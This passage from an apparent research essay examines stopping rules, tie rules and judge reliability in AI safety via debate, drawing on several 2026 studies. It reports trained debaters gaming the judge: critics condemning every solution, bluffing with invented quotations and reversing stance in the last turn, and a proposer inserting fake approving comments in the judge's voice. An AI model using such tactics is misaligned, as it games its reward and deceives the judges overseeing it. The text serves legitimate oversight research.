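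At a fee of 0.01, each debater's fees total 0.31 on average. The honest debater still comes out ahead, but its opponent loses the debate as well as the fees, so the opponent would do better to give up. At a fee of 0.03, the honest debater's fees would total 0.93, more than the 0.5 it would gain, so it should quit if it expects the opponent to keep looping. A fee meant to prevent stalling can therefore help the debater that stalls.

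Charging debaters to continue works badly when an argument is obfuscated. A critic that can tell there is a flaw but can't locate it might have a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it in ten choices. At 0.01 each, those choices cost 0.1 for an expected gain of less than 0.001, so the critic won't pay. A proposer that is ahead has no reason to pay either. The engineer shouldn't treat the critic's refusal as a concession, and the rules still need a default verdict for debates that end this way.

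Michael and colleagues penalized only the judge for extra rounds. They worried that if longer debates also lowered the debaters' scores, a debater who expected to lose would argue badly on purpose to finish sooner. Barnes and Christiano's scheme reduces this problem because a debater can avoid the penalty by declining to continue.

### Stopping at a probability bound

The statistician Abraham Wald devised a test in the 1940s for deciding between two hypotheses while evidence is still arriving. Morandi applies it to debates among AI agents. In a debate about a single claim, the judge would keep track of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence so far is if the claim is true than if it is false. Let α be the allowed chance of accepting a false claim and β the allowed chance of rejecting a true one. After each round, the judge:

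- accepts if the ratio is at least (1 − β)/α
- rejects if it is at most β/(1 − α)
- continues otherwise.

With α = 1% and β = 10%, the judge accepts when the ratio reaches 0.9/0.01, or 90, and rejects when it falls to 0.1/0.99, or about 0.1. Suppose each round favours the true side 60% of the time. A favourable round then multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and an unfavourable one divides it by 1.5. Acceptance takes 12 favourable rounds in a row, since 1.5¹¹ is about 86 and 1.5¹² is about 130. Rejection takes six unfavourable rounds in a row.

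Runs like that are rare, and each unfavourable round cancels a favourable one. On average, the test takes 52 rounds when the claim is true and 29 when it is false. It is much quicker if each round is more informative:

| Rounds that favour the true side | Favourable rounds in a row to accept | Unfavourable rounds in a row to reject | Average length if true | Average length if false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
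| 60% | 12 | 6 | 52 | 29 |
| 75% | 5 | 3 | 9.4 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 3 | 2 | 3.7 | 2.5 |

The test needs a cap on the number of rounds, because the ratio could otherwise take indefinitely long to cross a bound. If rounds favour the true side 60% of the time and the cap is 12 rounds, about 97% of debates about true claims reach the cap. The default verdict then decides nearly all of these debates, and if that default is rejection, the 10% limit on false rejections no longer holds. Morandi recommends recording debates that reach the cap separately from those the test decided.

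The bounds don't account for what the engineer believed before the debate. A ratio of 90 raises a starting belief of 50% to 98.9%, but raises one of 20% to only 95.7%. Starting from 20%, the engineer would need a ratio of 396 to reach the 99% standard. The judge should therefore set the upper bound high enough to meet the standard of proof from the engineer's starting belief.

### When the debaters choose the evidence

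Wald's guarantee depends on knowing how often false claims produce favourable rounds, and debaters can change that rate because they choose what the engineer sees. The proposer of a harmful change could fill its turns with correct claims about harmless parts of the code. In the example with 60% and 40%, the test accepts a false claim 0.7% of the time. If the proposer raises the share of favourable rounds for a false claim from 40% to 50%, the test accepts it 33% of the time. If every round looks favourable, the engineer accepts the claim after 12 rounds.

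A capable critic has the opposite effect because it chooses the most damaging evidence. The developer should therefore use debates about claims with known answers, in which both sides try hard to win, to measure how informative a round is. More training can change the debaters' tactics, so the developer has to repeat the measurement afterwards.

Rounds also overlap in content, so the engineer may count the same evidence twice. Morandi simulated this with scores correlated from one round to the next. With a 5% limit on each kind of error, the error rates were below 2% for independent rounds and about 7% for strongly correlated ones. That increase is modest, but the simulation didn't include a debater that deliberately repeats its most persuasive point, and Morandi lists adversarial debates as untested.

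The guarantee is safer if the engineer chooses the evidence. Suppose a bad argument would have 100 false steps out of 1,000, and the engineer checks steps at random and recognises any false one. Each clean check multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1/0.9, so 43 clean checks bring it above 90. The engineer rejects the argument immediately on finding a false step. If a bad argument would have only one false step, the engineer would need 4,498 clean checks to bring the ratio above 90.

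### Stopping when opinions settle

Another approach is to end the debate when opinions stop changing. Most research on this rule concerns multi-agent debate, in which several AI agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The agents aren't assigned sides, and the majority's answer usually becomes the group's. But in a debate before a judge, the two debaters have opposite goals, so they may never agree, even when one is plainly wrong.

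Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, had seven AI agents judge answers to questions. After each round, they counted how many agents were right on each question in a set, and they stopped when the distribution of these counts had barely changed for two rounds in a row. Debates stopped after two to eight rounds, and accuracy was at most about one percentage point lower than after ten full rounds. But stability didn't mean that the agents were right, since in one set, by the second round, the seven agents were either all right or all wrong on most questions. The developer also needs questions with known answers to choose a stopping point this way, because the method counts correct answers.

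*HCP-MAD* (2026) describes a rule for detecting deadlock between two agents. If they keep swapping answers, or if each keeps its own differing answer, the debate ends and the system passes the question to another stage. This is sensible for cooperating agents. But debaters who are assigned opposing positions normally keep them, so the same rule would end almost every such debate early.

In a two-sided debate, the judge's belief can settle at, say, 55% for several rounds. That is a good reason to stop the debate but not to accept the claim. The debater that is ahead can also keep the belief steady by repeating itself. Morandi simulated a rule that stopped the debate and decided it once a score changed by no more than 0.05 between rounds. The rule was right 50.1% of the time, no better than a coin toss.

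Agreement can also be uninformative. Morandi tested Wald's method with three AI agents and a judge model that scored how closely their answers agreed. On school arithmetic problems, the score helped separate right answers from wrong ones, and the debates nearly always stopped after one round. On multiple-choice questions, the average agreement score in a small calibration sample was 0.95 when the group was wrong and 0.93 when it was right. Because the score barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, 99.5% of debates ran to the eight-round cap. A developer who sees most debates reach the cap should check whether the judge's score helps separate right answers from wrong ones before allowing more rounds.

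Discussion can also turn disagreement into a shared mistake. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had three AI models debate 4,158 multiple-choice questions for four rounds. The models initially disagreed on 1,963 questions, and they ended up unanimously choosing a wrong answer on 23.9% of those. More discussion doesn't reliably correct such mistakes. *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026) had AI agents judge whether documents were relevant to a search, and followed 651 cases in which the agents agreed in the first round. The rate of false agreement was 5.0% after the first round, 3.9% after the second and 5.1% after the fifth.

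Wang and colleagues propose deciding whether to act on an answer or refer it to a person, instead of stopping when the models agree. They averaged the models' probabilities for each answer and used questions with known answers to set a cut-off. The system listed every answer above the cut-off, chosen so that the list would contain the right answer about 95% of the time, and acted only if the list had exactly one answer. After the last round, 81.9% of the unanimous wrong answers and 31.9% of the unanimous right ones came with a longer list, so they would be sent to a person. A simple rule that acted only when the leading answer had an average probability of at least 95% performed about as well.

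The 95% guarantee holds only for a round chosen in advance. It doesn't cover a system that checks after every round and stops at the first list with one answer, because each check is another chance to make a mistake. With four independent checks, each with a 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 18.5%. The rounds of one debate aren't independent, so the true figure could be quite different, but the developer can't assume it is still 5%.

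### How agreement forms

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) examined why AI judges come to agree. Seven models from different companies first voted independently on whether each of 600 pieces of code was correct. In each of three further rounds, every judge saw the other six verdicts with short excerpts of the reasoning, then voted again. A full set of tests on the code showed which verdicts were right.

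Some replies were impossible to read as verdicts, so Shu compared the rounds using the 291 pieces of code that had usable votes throughout:

| | Unanimous votes | Majority correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent vote | 39.5% | 91.8% |
| After one round | 95.2% | 92.4% |
| After two rounds | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| After three rounds | 99.3% | 92.4% |

The majority of judges was wrong on 24 pieces of code at first, and at least one judge dissented in 16 of those cases. After three rounds of discussion, the majority was wrong on 22, all unanimously. The discussion hardly changed the number of mistakes, but it removed the disagreement that could have warned someone about them.

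Most of this agreement would have formed without any arguments. On 280 pieces of code, Shu compared the full discussion with simpler versions of the first round. Asking each judge to reconsider without seeing the other votes produced about 80% of the rise in unanimity. Showing the real votes without the reasoning produced about 92%. In a related test with randomly generated votes, about 90% of the judges who changed their verdicts moved towards the random majority. The reasoning excerpts therefore added little, but they were at most 400 characters long, and fuller arguments might have had more effect.

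Shu also replaced each judge's vote in turn with the result of running a fifth of the tests. Before discussion, this changed the majority in 8 of 2,037 trials, and every change corrected a mistake. After one round of discussion, it changed no majorities, because the judges were almost never split closely enough for one vote to matter.

The missing votes limit these results. The code Shu had to drop was much more contested, so the remaining 291 pieces were easier than average. But most of the unreadable replies came from one model, and the same pattern appeared without it. Deadlocked juries face a similar pressure to agree, so judges should vote before they confer. They should also see any available test results before the discussion. A unanimous vote after discussion shouldn't count as several independent opinions.

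### Whether more rounds help

More rounds are useful if they expose mistakes that the judge would otherwise reward. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this in 2026 using best-of-*N* sampling, a substitute for training that takes less compute. An AI model, the proposer, writes *N* answers to a problem, and the experimenter selects the one the judge rates highest. Increasing *N* gives the proposer more chances to find an answer the judge will favor, whether or not it is right.

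The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both debaters and a weaker model as the judge, on 28 programming problems, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs. For each problem, Sonnet wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The researchers compared three formats: the solution alone, with a critique, and with both a critique and a rebuttal.

When the judge saw only the solution to a programming problem, choosing from more solutions raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. This is judge hacking, winning by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. Adding a critique stopped the fall in accuracy on programming problems and reduced judge hacking on proofs. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on proofs.

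Extra text could explain these gains, so the researchers also gave the proposer as much room to think as the longest debate used. Debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, but extra thinking did better on the proofs. The best number of rounds therefore depends on the task, and a developer should choose it by testing on problems like those the debaters will face.

One programming problem shows how another round might change the verdict. It asked for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a network. For a walk starting in the middle of a line of three points, the proposed formula gave 6. In the strongest critique, the critic calculated 4 and called the formula wrong, and the judge's probability that the solution was correct fell to zero. The right answer is 5, so the formula and the critic's calculation were both wrong. A rebuttal could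 expose the critic's mistake and persuade the judge to accept the faulty formula. The critic could then reply with the correct figure and reverse the verdict again.

The study tested too few problems to support broad conclusions. Choosing the critic's best critiques instead of ordinary ones made no clear difference to accuracy. Best-of-N sampling also doesn't change the model, so it can't show whether a proposer would learn a trick that works on many problems. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, added a rebuttal round to actual debate training. Arcadia Alignment couldn't cheaply test much longer debates, because the number of possible debates multiplies with every round. Even with one critique and one rebuttal, each problem took more than 52,000 debater calls and cost about $500.

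## What the tie rule teaches debaters during training

When verdicts serve as training rewards, the default verdict determines which debater is rewarded for a stalemate, and debaters learn to produce more of the stalemates that reward them. The rule changes which cases arise, as in Kaplow's argument about courts, so a developer can't choose a default just by looking at the stalemates that occur before training.

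### A small model of tie payoffs

This illustrative model uses invented numbers. The proposer scores 1 if the judge accepts its claim and 0 if the judge rejects it. Debates about false claims end in stalemate with probability *s*, and the proposer loses the rest. Debates about true claims end in stalemate with probability *t*, and the proposer wins the rest. In a stalemate, the proposer gets *v* and the critic gets 1 − *v*.

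On average, a true claim earns the proposer (1 − *t*) + *tv* and a false one earns it *sv*. The reward for making true claims instead of false ones is the difference:

(1 − *t*) − *v*(*s* − *t*)

If 80% of debates about false claims stall and 30% of debates about true ones do, the three obvious tie rules give these results:

| Result of a stalemate | *v* | A true claim earns | A false claim earns | Difference |
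| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proposer loses | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Points are split | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Proposer wins | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

True claims earn more than false ones under all three rules. But if the proposer wins ties, a false claim earns 80% as much as a true one, so a proposer may learn to make false claims instead if true ones are much harder to produce.

These figures favour rejection by default, but they assume that *s* and *t* stay the same during training. When the proposer loses ties, the difference is 1 − *t*, so it depends only on how often true claims stall. The critic has a strong reason to stall true claims, because it earns 1 for a stalemate and 0 for losing. It gains nothing by stalling a false claim, since it would have won anyway.

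When the proposer wins ties, the difference is 1 − *s*, and the proposer gains by stalling debates about its false claims. Splitting the points in a tie halves the incentive to stall but gives it to both sides.

Suppose the proposer loses ties and critics learn to stall 90% of debates about true claims, while *s* stays at 80%. The difference falls from 0.7 to 0.1. Splitting the points would now give 0.15 and ruling for the proposer would give 0.2, which reverses the ranking of the three rules. Ruling for the proposer wouldn't work for long, though, because proposers would then have a reason to stall and *s* would start to rise. The developer should keep measuring both rates during training, using claims with known answers.

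A small difference also slows training. Many training methods compare several attempts at the same problem and reinforce the ones that score above average. Suppose four of eight attempts are right and the proposer loses ties. All four right answers stall less than 1% of the time if 30% of true claims stall, but about 66% of the time if 90% do. All eight attempts then score zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

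### Critics that attacked every solution

Wells and colleagues saw critics move in this direction when they trained debaters in 2026. They used Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open language model, as both proposer and critic, and a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, as judge. The debates covered the harder problems from a competition mathematics dataset. In the shorter of two formats, the proposer gave a solution and the critic responded. In the longer one, the proposer then answered the critic, and the critic spoke again.

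For comparison, the researchers trained proposers without a critic. They rewarded one for convincing the same judge and another for giving the correct answer. In every run, the proposer's solutions became more accurate on problems it hadn't trained on. With the weak judge, both debate formats did better than training against the judge alone and worse than rewarding correct answers.

Meanwhile, the judge's verdicts got worse, and in the longer format they became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, for example by calling it incomplete or "not sufficient as a proof". Wells and colleagues called these spurious critiques. In the longer format, the critic also learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct, then call it incorrect in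 the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

The judge was persuaded in most of these debates, so they weren't strictly stalemates. But the effect on the rewards was the same as if *t* had risen under a rule that favours the critic. Replacing the judge with an untrained copy of the debaters' model slowed the trend but didn't stop it.

The judge chose among three verdicts instead of two. Wells and colleagues weren't sure they had defined the verdicts correctly, and thought changing the definitions might reduce judge hacking. A third verdict can't solve the problem if the critic still gets more reward for talking the judge into a rejection.

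The solutions kept improving even as the judge rejected more of the correct ones. This is consistent with the model, in which true claims earn more than false ones as long as some true claims still win. The training method may also have helped, because it ran eight debates on each problem and compared each proposer's reward with the average of the eight. If a harsh critic lowers every score by the same amount, the comparison doesn't change. A solution that scores 0.3 when the average is 0.1 is reinforced as strongly as one that scores 0.9 when the average is 0.7.

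The critic would condemn the billing change whether or not it was safe, so the debate would be useless to the engineer deciding whether to merge it. A developer who only wants a better proposer might still accept this.

These results are preliminary. The published curves came from one run of each setup (a single random seed), and the researchers had spent more effort on the instructions for debate than on those for the judge-only run. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the debating model could already solve most of the problems. They think this is why Wells and colleagues artificially weakened it by limiting its private reasoning to 768 tokens (words or pieces of words).

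### Debate training at Google DeepMind

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used harder problems and more capable models. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about two thirds of them on its own. One larger model played both debaters, starting slightly below the judge's level and soon overtaking it.

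A proposer trained without a critic learned to hack the judge by writing comments, in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic, that approved its own solution. By 60% of the way through training, it did this almost every time. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The proposer's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

With a critic, the proposer reached a slightly higher accuracy and stayed near it:

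| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
| --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the other two methods, but that is only about two percentage points. Its stability is more useful, because a developer who lacks the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked. A method that stays at its peak is therefore safer than one that has to be stopped at the right moment.

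This worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critic's statements. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer statements, exploited the judge's preference for long answers and won almost every debate. The proposer's accuracy collapsed. If the critic always wins, the proposer gets no reward for true or false claims, so it has no reason to prefer true ones. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless the rules restrict the players.

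Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all worked, with a penalty that grew with the number of words over the limit. At 150 words, the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debate, but the proposer's accuracy held up.

The critics still became less honest. One version of their instructions told them to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm any solution that had no important flaws. They often did so early in training, but rarely by the end. Another version told critics that if they found no error, they should avoid calling the solution correct and point the judge to the part that most needed checking. Under both versions, the critics ended up pointing out skipped steps, some of which were genuine gaps, and quibbling about ambiguities such as whether a number had to be real.

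The rewards help explain the quibbling, because they gave critics a reason to create a little uncertainty. Each side's reward was its share of the judge's votes, so a critic received 0.25 for a quibble that won two votes out of eight, but nothing for a concession that convinced the judge every time. If the majority had decided the whole reward, the critic would have received nothing for the quibble either.

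The judge had to name one debater in each vote and couldn't declare a tie. In a setup like this, *v* depends on how the judge votes when it is unsure, and the developer hasn't chosen it. If an undecided judge names the critic seven times out of eight, *v* is 0.125. If it tends to favor the proposer, *v* might be 0.8. To estimate *v*, the developer could have people pick out debates that ended in stalemate and average the judge's votes on them.

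Kenton and colleagues also tried letting debates end in a draw. In preliminary runs, neither allowing draws nor using a critic that didn't learn worked better than training without a critic. They concluded that training the critic alongside the proposer was essential. Improving the critic made no clear difference in Arcadia Alignment's best-of-*N* experiments, but the two methods differ too much for a comparison to show which conclusion is right.

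Critics may not keep getting better at stalling. Kenton and colleagues matched debaters against slightly earlier and later versions of their opponents to check for progress that a steady win rate might hide. With a 100-word limit, the critic improved clearly for roughly the first quarter of training and the proposer for about the first 40%. After that, neither made consistent progress. In the model's terms, a word limit might keep *t* from reaching 1.

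### Making the proposer supply the proof

Under another of the judge's rules in the Google DeepMind study, the proposer could use standard facts from an undergraduate mathematics degree without proving them. If it relied on a more advanced result without a complete proof, the judge had to mark the solution incorrect. The judge's instructions included a warning that the proposer might cite results that don't exist.

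This rule puts the burden of proof on the proposer when a debate reaches a stalemate because the judge can't tell whether a cited theorem is real. It is an exception to the judge's main instruction, which was to consider only whether the final answer was correct. Under the rule, a solution with the right answer can lose for lack of a proof, so some correct solutions are rejected to avoid accepting incorrect ones.

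A narrow rule like this gives the critic less to exploit than a general rule that the proposer loses whenever the judge is unsure. The critic can confuse a judge into being unsure, but it can't remove a proof that the proposer has written. The researchers didn't limit the length of the solution, so the proposer had room to include one. The critic can still exploit the rule by arguing that a familiar theorem is advanced, since the judge decides which results count as standard.

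The tie rule wasn't enough to prevent judge hacking. The judge had the same instruction when there was no critic, and the proposer still won with shortcuts and confident language. Since the rule applied with and without a critic, comparing the two setups can't show how much the rule helped.

Under the rules for the billing change, any claim about outside software could count as unproved unless the proposer includes documentation or a test. The proposer would then know what to provide and couldn't just assert that the bank never confirms the same payment twice. The critic couldn't defeat good documentation by sounding alarmed.

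### Who gets the last word

Wells and colleagues attributed the spurious critiques to the critic always gaining from a rejection and always speaking last. Kenton and colleagues also think the critic has an advantage because it can adapt its attack to a solution the proposer has already committed to. They see this as partly desirable, since it forces the proposer to write an overwhelmingly convincing solution. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. After training, they keep only the model's ability to write the first solution, so a dishonest critic does no harm if the solutions are good.

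Letting the proposer reply can reduce the critic's advantage. Kenton and colleagues tested this with the normal judge and with a weakened one, which couldn't reason privately and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. Against the weakened judge, the critic relied on bluffs, such as inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. Adding a rebuttal made this judge's verdicts more reliable and raised the proposer's accuracy almost to its level with the normal judge and no rebuttal. Preliminary runs with the normal judge showed no benefit from a rebuttal.

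In one debate with the weakened judge, the critic told the judge to examine the proposer's calculation of a derivative but didn't say that anything was wrong with it. The proposer replied that the calculation was standard and correct, which it was, and the judge accepted the solution. The proposer also learned less helpful rebuttals, such as using capital letters and accusing the critic of misconduct.

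Rebuttals may be more useful in training than in debates between models that were not trained to win. Elasky and colleagues studied debates of the second kind and found that rebuttals neither improved nor worsened the verdicts. The critics in those debates had no reward for bluffing, so the proposers probably had fewer bluffs to expose.

Wells and colleagues suggested having both sides write their final statements at the same time. In the billing debate, this would stop the critic from waiting for the proposer's last defence and tailoring an attack to it. But neither side could answer a new argument in the other's final statement. In the discussion of *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a debate researcher warned that both sides might save arguments for the end unless the rules also restrict new ones. Neither training study tested simultaneous statements.

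### Penalising spurious critiques

Wells and colleagues also proposed a large penalty for the critic if the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. They haven't reported testing this either. The penalty depends on the judge to decide which critiques are spurious, and the critic has learned to mislead that judge.

A penalty for spurious critiques can also deter honest ones. Suppose a successful critique scores 1 and silence scores 0. If a bluff persuades the judge 60% of the time and the judge recognises it as spurious 20% of the time, the penalty has to exceed 3 to make bluffing worse than silence. Now suppose an honest critic detects that an argument is flawed but can't find the flaw. It persuades the judge only 30% of the time, and the judge wrongly calls its critique spurious 20% of the time. Any penalty above 1.5 makes silence the better option for this critic, so a penalty large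 enough to deter the bluff also deters the honest warning.

The rules could limit the penalty to false statements that the judge can check. The judge can easily catch an invented quotation by comparing it with the solution. If the critic says that line 212 releases the lock and it doesn't, the engineer can see that too. The rules wouldn't penalize vague condemnation, but the judge could ignore any critique that doesn't identify a step.

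A word limit is simpler, and Google DeepMind's experiments support it. The limit does little harm when the solution has one clear error. In one of their debates, the proposer found the minimum of an expression by assuming that a certain sum could be as low as about 3.62. The critic explained in fewer than 100 words that no numbers allowed by the problem could have that sum, and the judge ruled against the solution. But Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a limit can stop a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. The engineer would need more than 100 words to understand a bug that depends on how five parts of the billing program interact.

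Another option is to reward the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whichever side that favours. Kenton and colleagues tried this with a proposer that didn't learn. The critic improved only slowly, even though the same model could learn to classify solutions as right or wrong when they rewarded it for that directly. They suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent to teach the critic much, or too hard to persuade. This method also requires known answers, which the developer won't have for the questions where debate is most needed.

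### Letting the critic concede

A critic can be more informative if it is willing to concede. Suppose a critic objects to 90% of wrong solutions and 20% of right ones. If a solution is 50% likely to be right before the debate, an objection lowers that to about 18%. If the critic learns to object to everything, an objection leaves the probability at 50%.

Elasky and colleagues let the critic choose its side. *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes how the critic reasons about the solution first and then agrees or disagrees with it. Elasky and colleagues report that most of the benefit came from the critic's opening stance, but they didn't train these critics to win. The critics at Google DeepMind could also concede, but they learned not to during training.

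The critic needs some reward for conceding, as *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* also notes. If a win scores 1, a loss scores 0 and a concession scores 0.3, the critic should concede whenever it has less than a 30% chance of persuading the judge. That would discourage hopeless quibbles but not a bluff that works 60% of the time. Stopping the bluff would take a reward above 0.6, which would also tempt the critic to concede when it has found a real flaw that the judge is only 50% likely to understand.

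If the critic's reward for conceding comes out of the proposer's reward, the proposer receives less for true claims. If the developer adds it instead, the debaters' total reward rises when the critic concedes, so the game is no longer zero-sum. Both debaters could then gain by agreeing, and they may learn to do so easily if one model plays both roles.

Giving both debaters the same reward when they agree can also leave the judge without useful evidence. In a 2026 experiment, the judge had to identify a handwritten digit from four of the image's 36 squares, two chosen by the proposer and two by the critic. When the critic only attacked the proposer's answer, the judge was right 92% of the time. In another version, the critic also had to name a digit before either side chose any squares, and the reward depended on which debater's digit the judge rated higher. If both named the same digit, the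 reward was zero whatever the judge saw, so neither had a reason to choose informative squares. The judge's accuracy in this version fell to 58%.

The proposer's answers were still right 94% of the time, much as in the runs by Wells and colleagues, where solutions improved as verdicts got worse. When the critic named its digit only after both sides had revealed their squares, the judge's accuracy recovered to 88%, but the proposer's fell to 88%. These results come from one set of simple images, and a judge that saw only squares chosen by the proposer did better still, at 96%. Even so, the results suggest that the best time to allow a concession depends on what the debate is for. A developer who keeps only the proposer can let the critic concede early, but the engineer, who has to act on the verdict, should hear the evidence before the critic is allowed to agree.

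## Testing whether judges can apply the rule

A default verdict has no effect if the judge never reports a stalemate. The judge has to notice that the debate has left them undecided, and then follow the default instead of picking the side they slightly prefer. Three studies from 2026 give some evidence about whether judges notice, but none directly tested whether judges then follow a default.

### Confidence before and after a debate

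In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro and colleagues tested 507 people and several AI judges on little-known developments in science and technology. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic passenger flights or only supported research into them. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again. In a comparison group, a single copy argued for one of the statements while the judge asked it questions.

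| | People, debate | People, single adviser | Claude Sonnet 4, debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judgements | 92 | 80 | 190 |
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% | 85.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% | 78.9% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 20.7% | 20.0% | 2.6% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4.3% | 22.5% | 8.9% |
| Average confidence before | 58.2 | 57.4 | 86.0 |
| Average confidence after | 67.9 | 73.4 | 84.7 |

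After a debate, 19 people corrected a mistake and only 4 abandoned a right answer. With a single adviser, 16 people corrected a mistake and 18 abandoned a right answer, but confidence rose more than after a debate. A judge can therefore stop feeling undecided without learning anything. An obfuscated argument might have a similar effect, because the critic has no specific objection to offer.

Verdicts given with high confidence were still more likely to be right. Carro and colleagues pooled the debate group with people who had also discussed their case with other judges. Overall, 61% of the verdicts were correct, compared with 75% of those with a confidence rating of at least 85. But only 28% of verdicts had ratings that high, and their accuracy was still far below the 99% standard for the billing change. The ratings also weren't probabilities. Someone who is "not at all confident" in choosing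 between two answers might think each is 50% likely, so a rating of 55 doesn't mean the judge thinks the chosen answer is 55% likely to be right.

Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% accuracy after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate, although its decline wasn't quite statistically significant. In another version, the researchers told Sonnet to start from a false belief about the topic. After the debate it was right only 8% of the time, but its average confidence was about 80. Sonnet may partly have been playing the role it was given, but a developer still can't assume that an AI judge will report low confidence when it is likely to be wrong.

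### Wording and speaking order

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge one debate each about a detective story. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The 68 debates were based on four stories. In 64 debates, the researchers had an AI rewrite one side's argument and rebuttal in a style meant to exploit a known bias. Each rewrite kept returning to its opening facts, ran longer, used jargon or relied on a logical fallacy.

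When the researchers rewrote the first speaker's case, 67% of judges chose the first speaker, compared with 50% when they rewrote the second speaker's case. The estimated shift towards the rewritten side is half of that gap, or 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 2.9 to 14.2). None of the four styles had a statistically significant effect by itself.

The story's evidence stayed the same, but the longer arguments included an extra supporting reason, so the versions differed in more than wording. Liu and colleagues also kept only rewrites that had moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction, so the results show what selected rhetoric can do but don't measure how often debaters would find it. Of the 72 people who read an unaltered debate, 71% chose the first speaker, so there is little sign that rewriting the first speaker's case helped it.

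People were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when that debater spoke second. But each story used only one speaking order, so the difference could be because two of the stories were easier. A better test would run every debate in both orders.

Unlike in the previous study, the most confident judges, who rated themselves 6 or 7 out of 7, were right less than half the time. Of the 242 people whose written explanations the researchers analysed, 42 expressed uncertainty, but this had no clear connection with accuracy. One judge wrote that there wasn't enough evidence against either of two porters, so "I'm just going with my gut". This judge had recognised a stalemate, but had to accuse someone and chose wrongly. A $0.50 bonus for the right answer also made guessing worthwhile.

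Judges who recognised the rhetoric were barely more accurate than those who didn't. The 88 people who later identified the rewritten side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else who read a rewritten debate, but they were right 52% of the time and the others 51%. Telling judges to distrust polished arguments might therefore make them harder to manipulate without making them more accurate.

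### How capable the judge and critic must be

In the three pairings where Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

An AI reviewer examined samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see whether the judges had checked anything themselves. In the three successful pairings, they had done so in 91–100% of the full debates. In the other two, they had done so in 31% and 53%, compared with 82% and 67% when there was no critic. No person has verified the reviewer's labels. There were also only five pairings, and the successful ones used the most capable models, so general ability could explain the difference.

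One of the weaker judges accepted a program that printed 4 for an input of zero when the right answer was 1. The critic had pointed out that the program failed on zero, but misreported its output. The judge replied that the program had a special rule for zero, which it didn't, and gave its verdict with 99% confidence. Stronger judges could also invent evidence. In another debate, one rejected a program because of an imaginary bug, although both debaters agreed that the program was correct and it passed all ten tests.

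Judges also made mistakes by following critics who were wrong. Across three pairings in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classified correctly, was 78–90% when the critic was right and 47–56% when the critic was wrong. Part of the drop may be because the questions the critic got wrong were harder. But if a judge mostly copies the critic, it is unlikely to notice a stalemate when the critic sounds sure.

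Elasky and colleagues reported that false acceptances fell by 7 to 10 percentage points as a share of all cases, including those with right answers. The results are less reassuring as a share of wrong answers. In the successful programming pairing, the judge accepted about 61% of wrong answers without a critic and still accepted about 33% with one.

A judge can also make fewer false acceptances simply by accepting less often. To rule this out, a developer can calculate a statistic called Youden's J:

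J = share of true claims accepted − share of false claims accepted

A judge that accepts everything, rejects everything or tosses a coin scores zero on J on average. In the successful programming pairing, adding the critic's opening statement raised acceptance of right answers by 2 percentage points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 35. For Claude Opus 4.5, it raised acceptance of right answers by 33 points and of wrong ones by 8.5, so Opus became more willing to accept answers in general but also better at distinguishing right from wrong ones. When a reader asked whether the benefits of debate came only from changes in judges' general willingness to accept answers, the researchers recalculated the benefits with J, and the successful pairings still benefited.

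Elasky and colleagues came close to testing a default verdict in their instructions for judging programs. They told the judge to lean towards "correct" when in doubt, and to mark a program incorrect only after finding a specific input that made it fail. In a later run, they removed these two instructions and two others. One judge's performance on debates barely changed, while another's got worse, partly because it returned more verdicts in an unreadable format. Since they removed four instructions at once, the effect of the default alone is unknown. The judge also had no way to report doubt.

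### What a forced choice hides

In 2024, experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues helped establish the usual design, in which a judge chooses between two answers. This design measures accuracy but can't show how a judge handles a stalemate.

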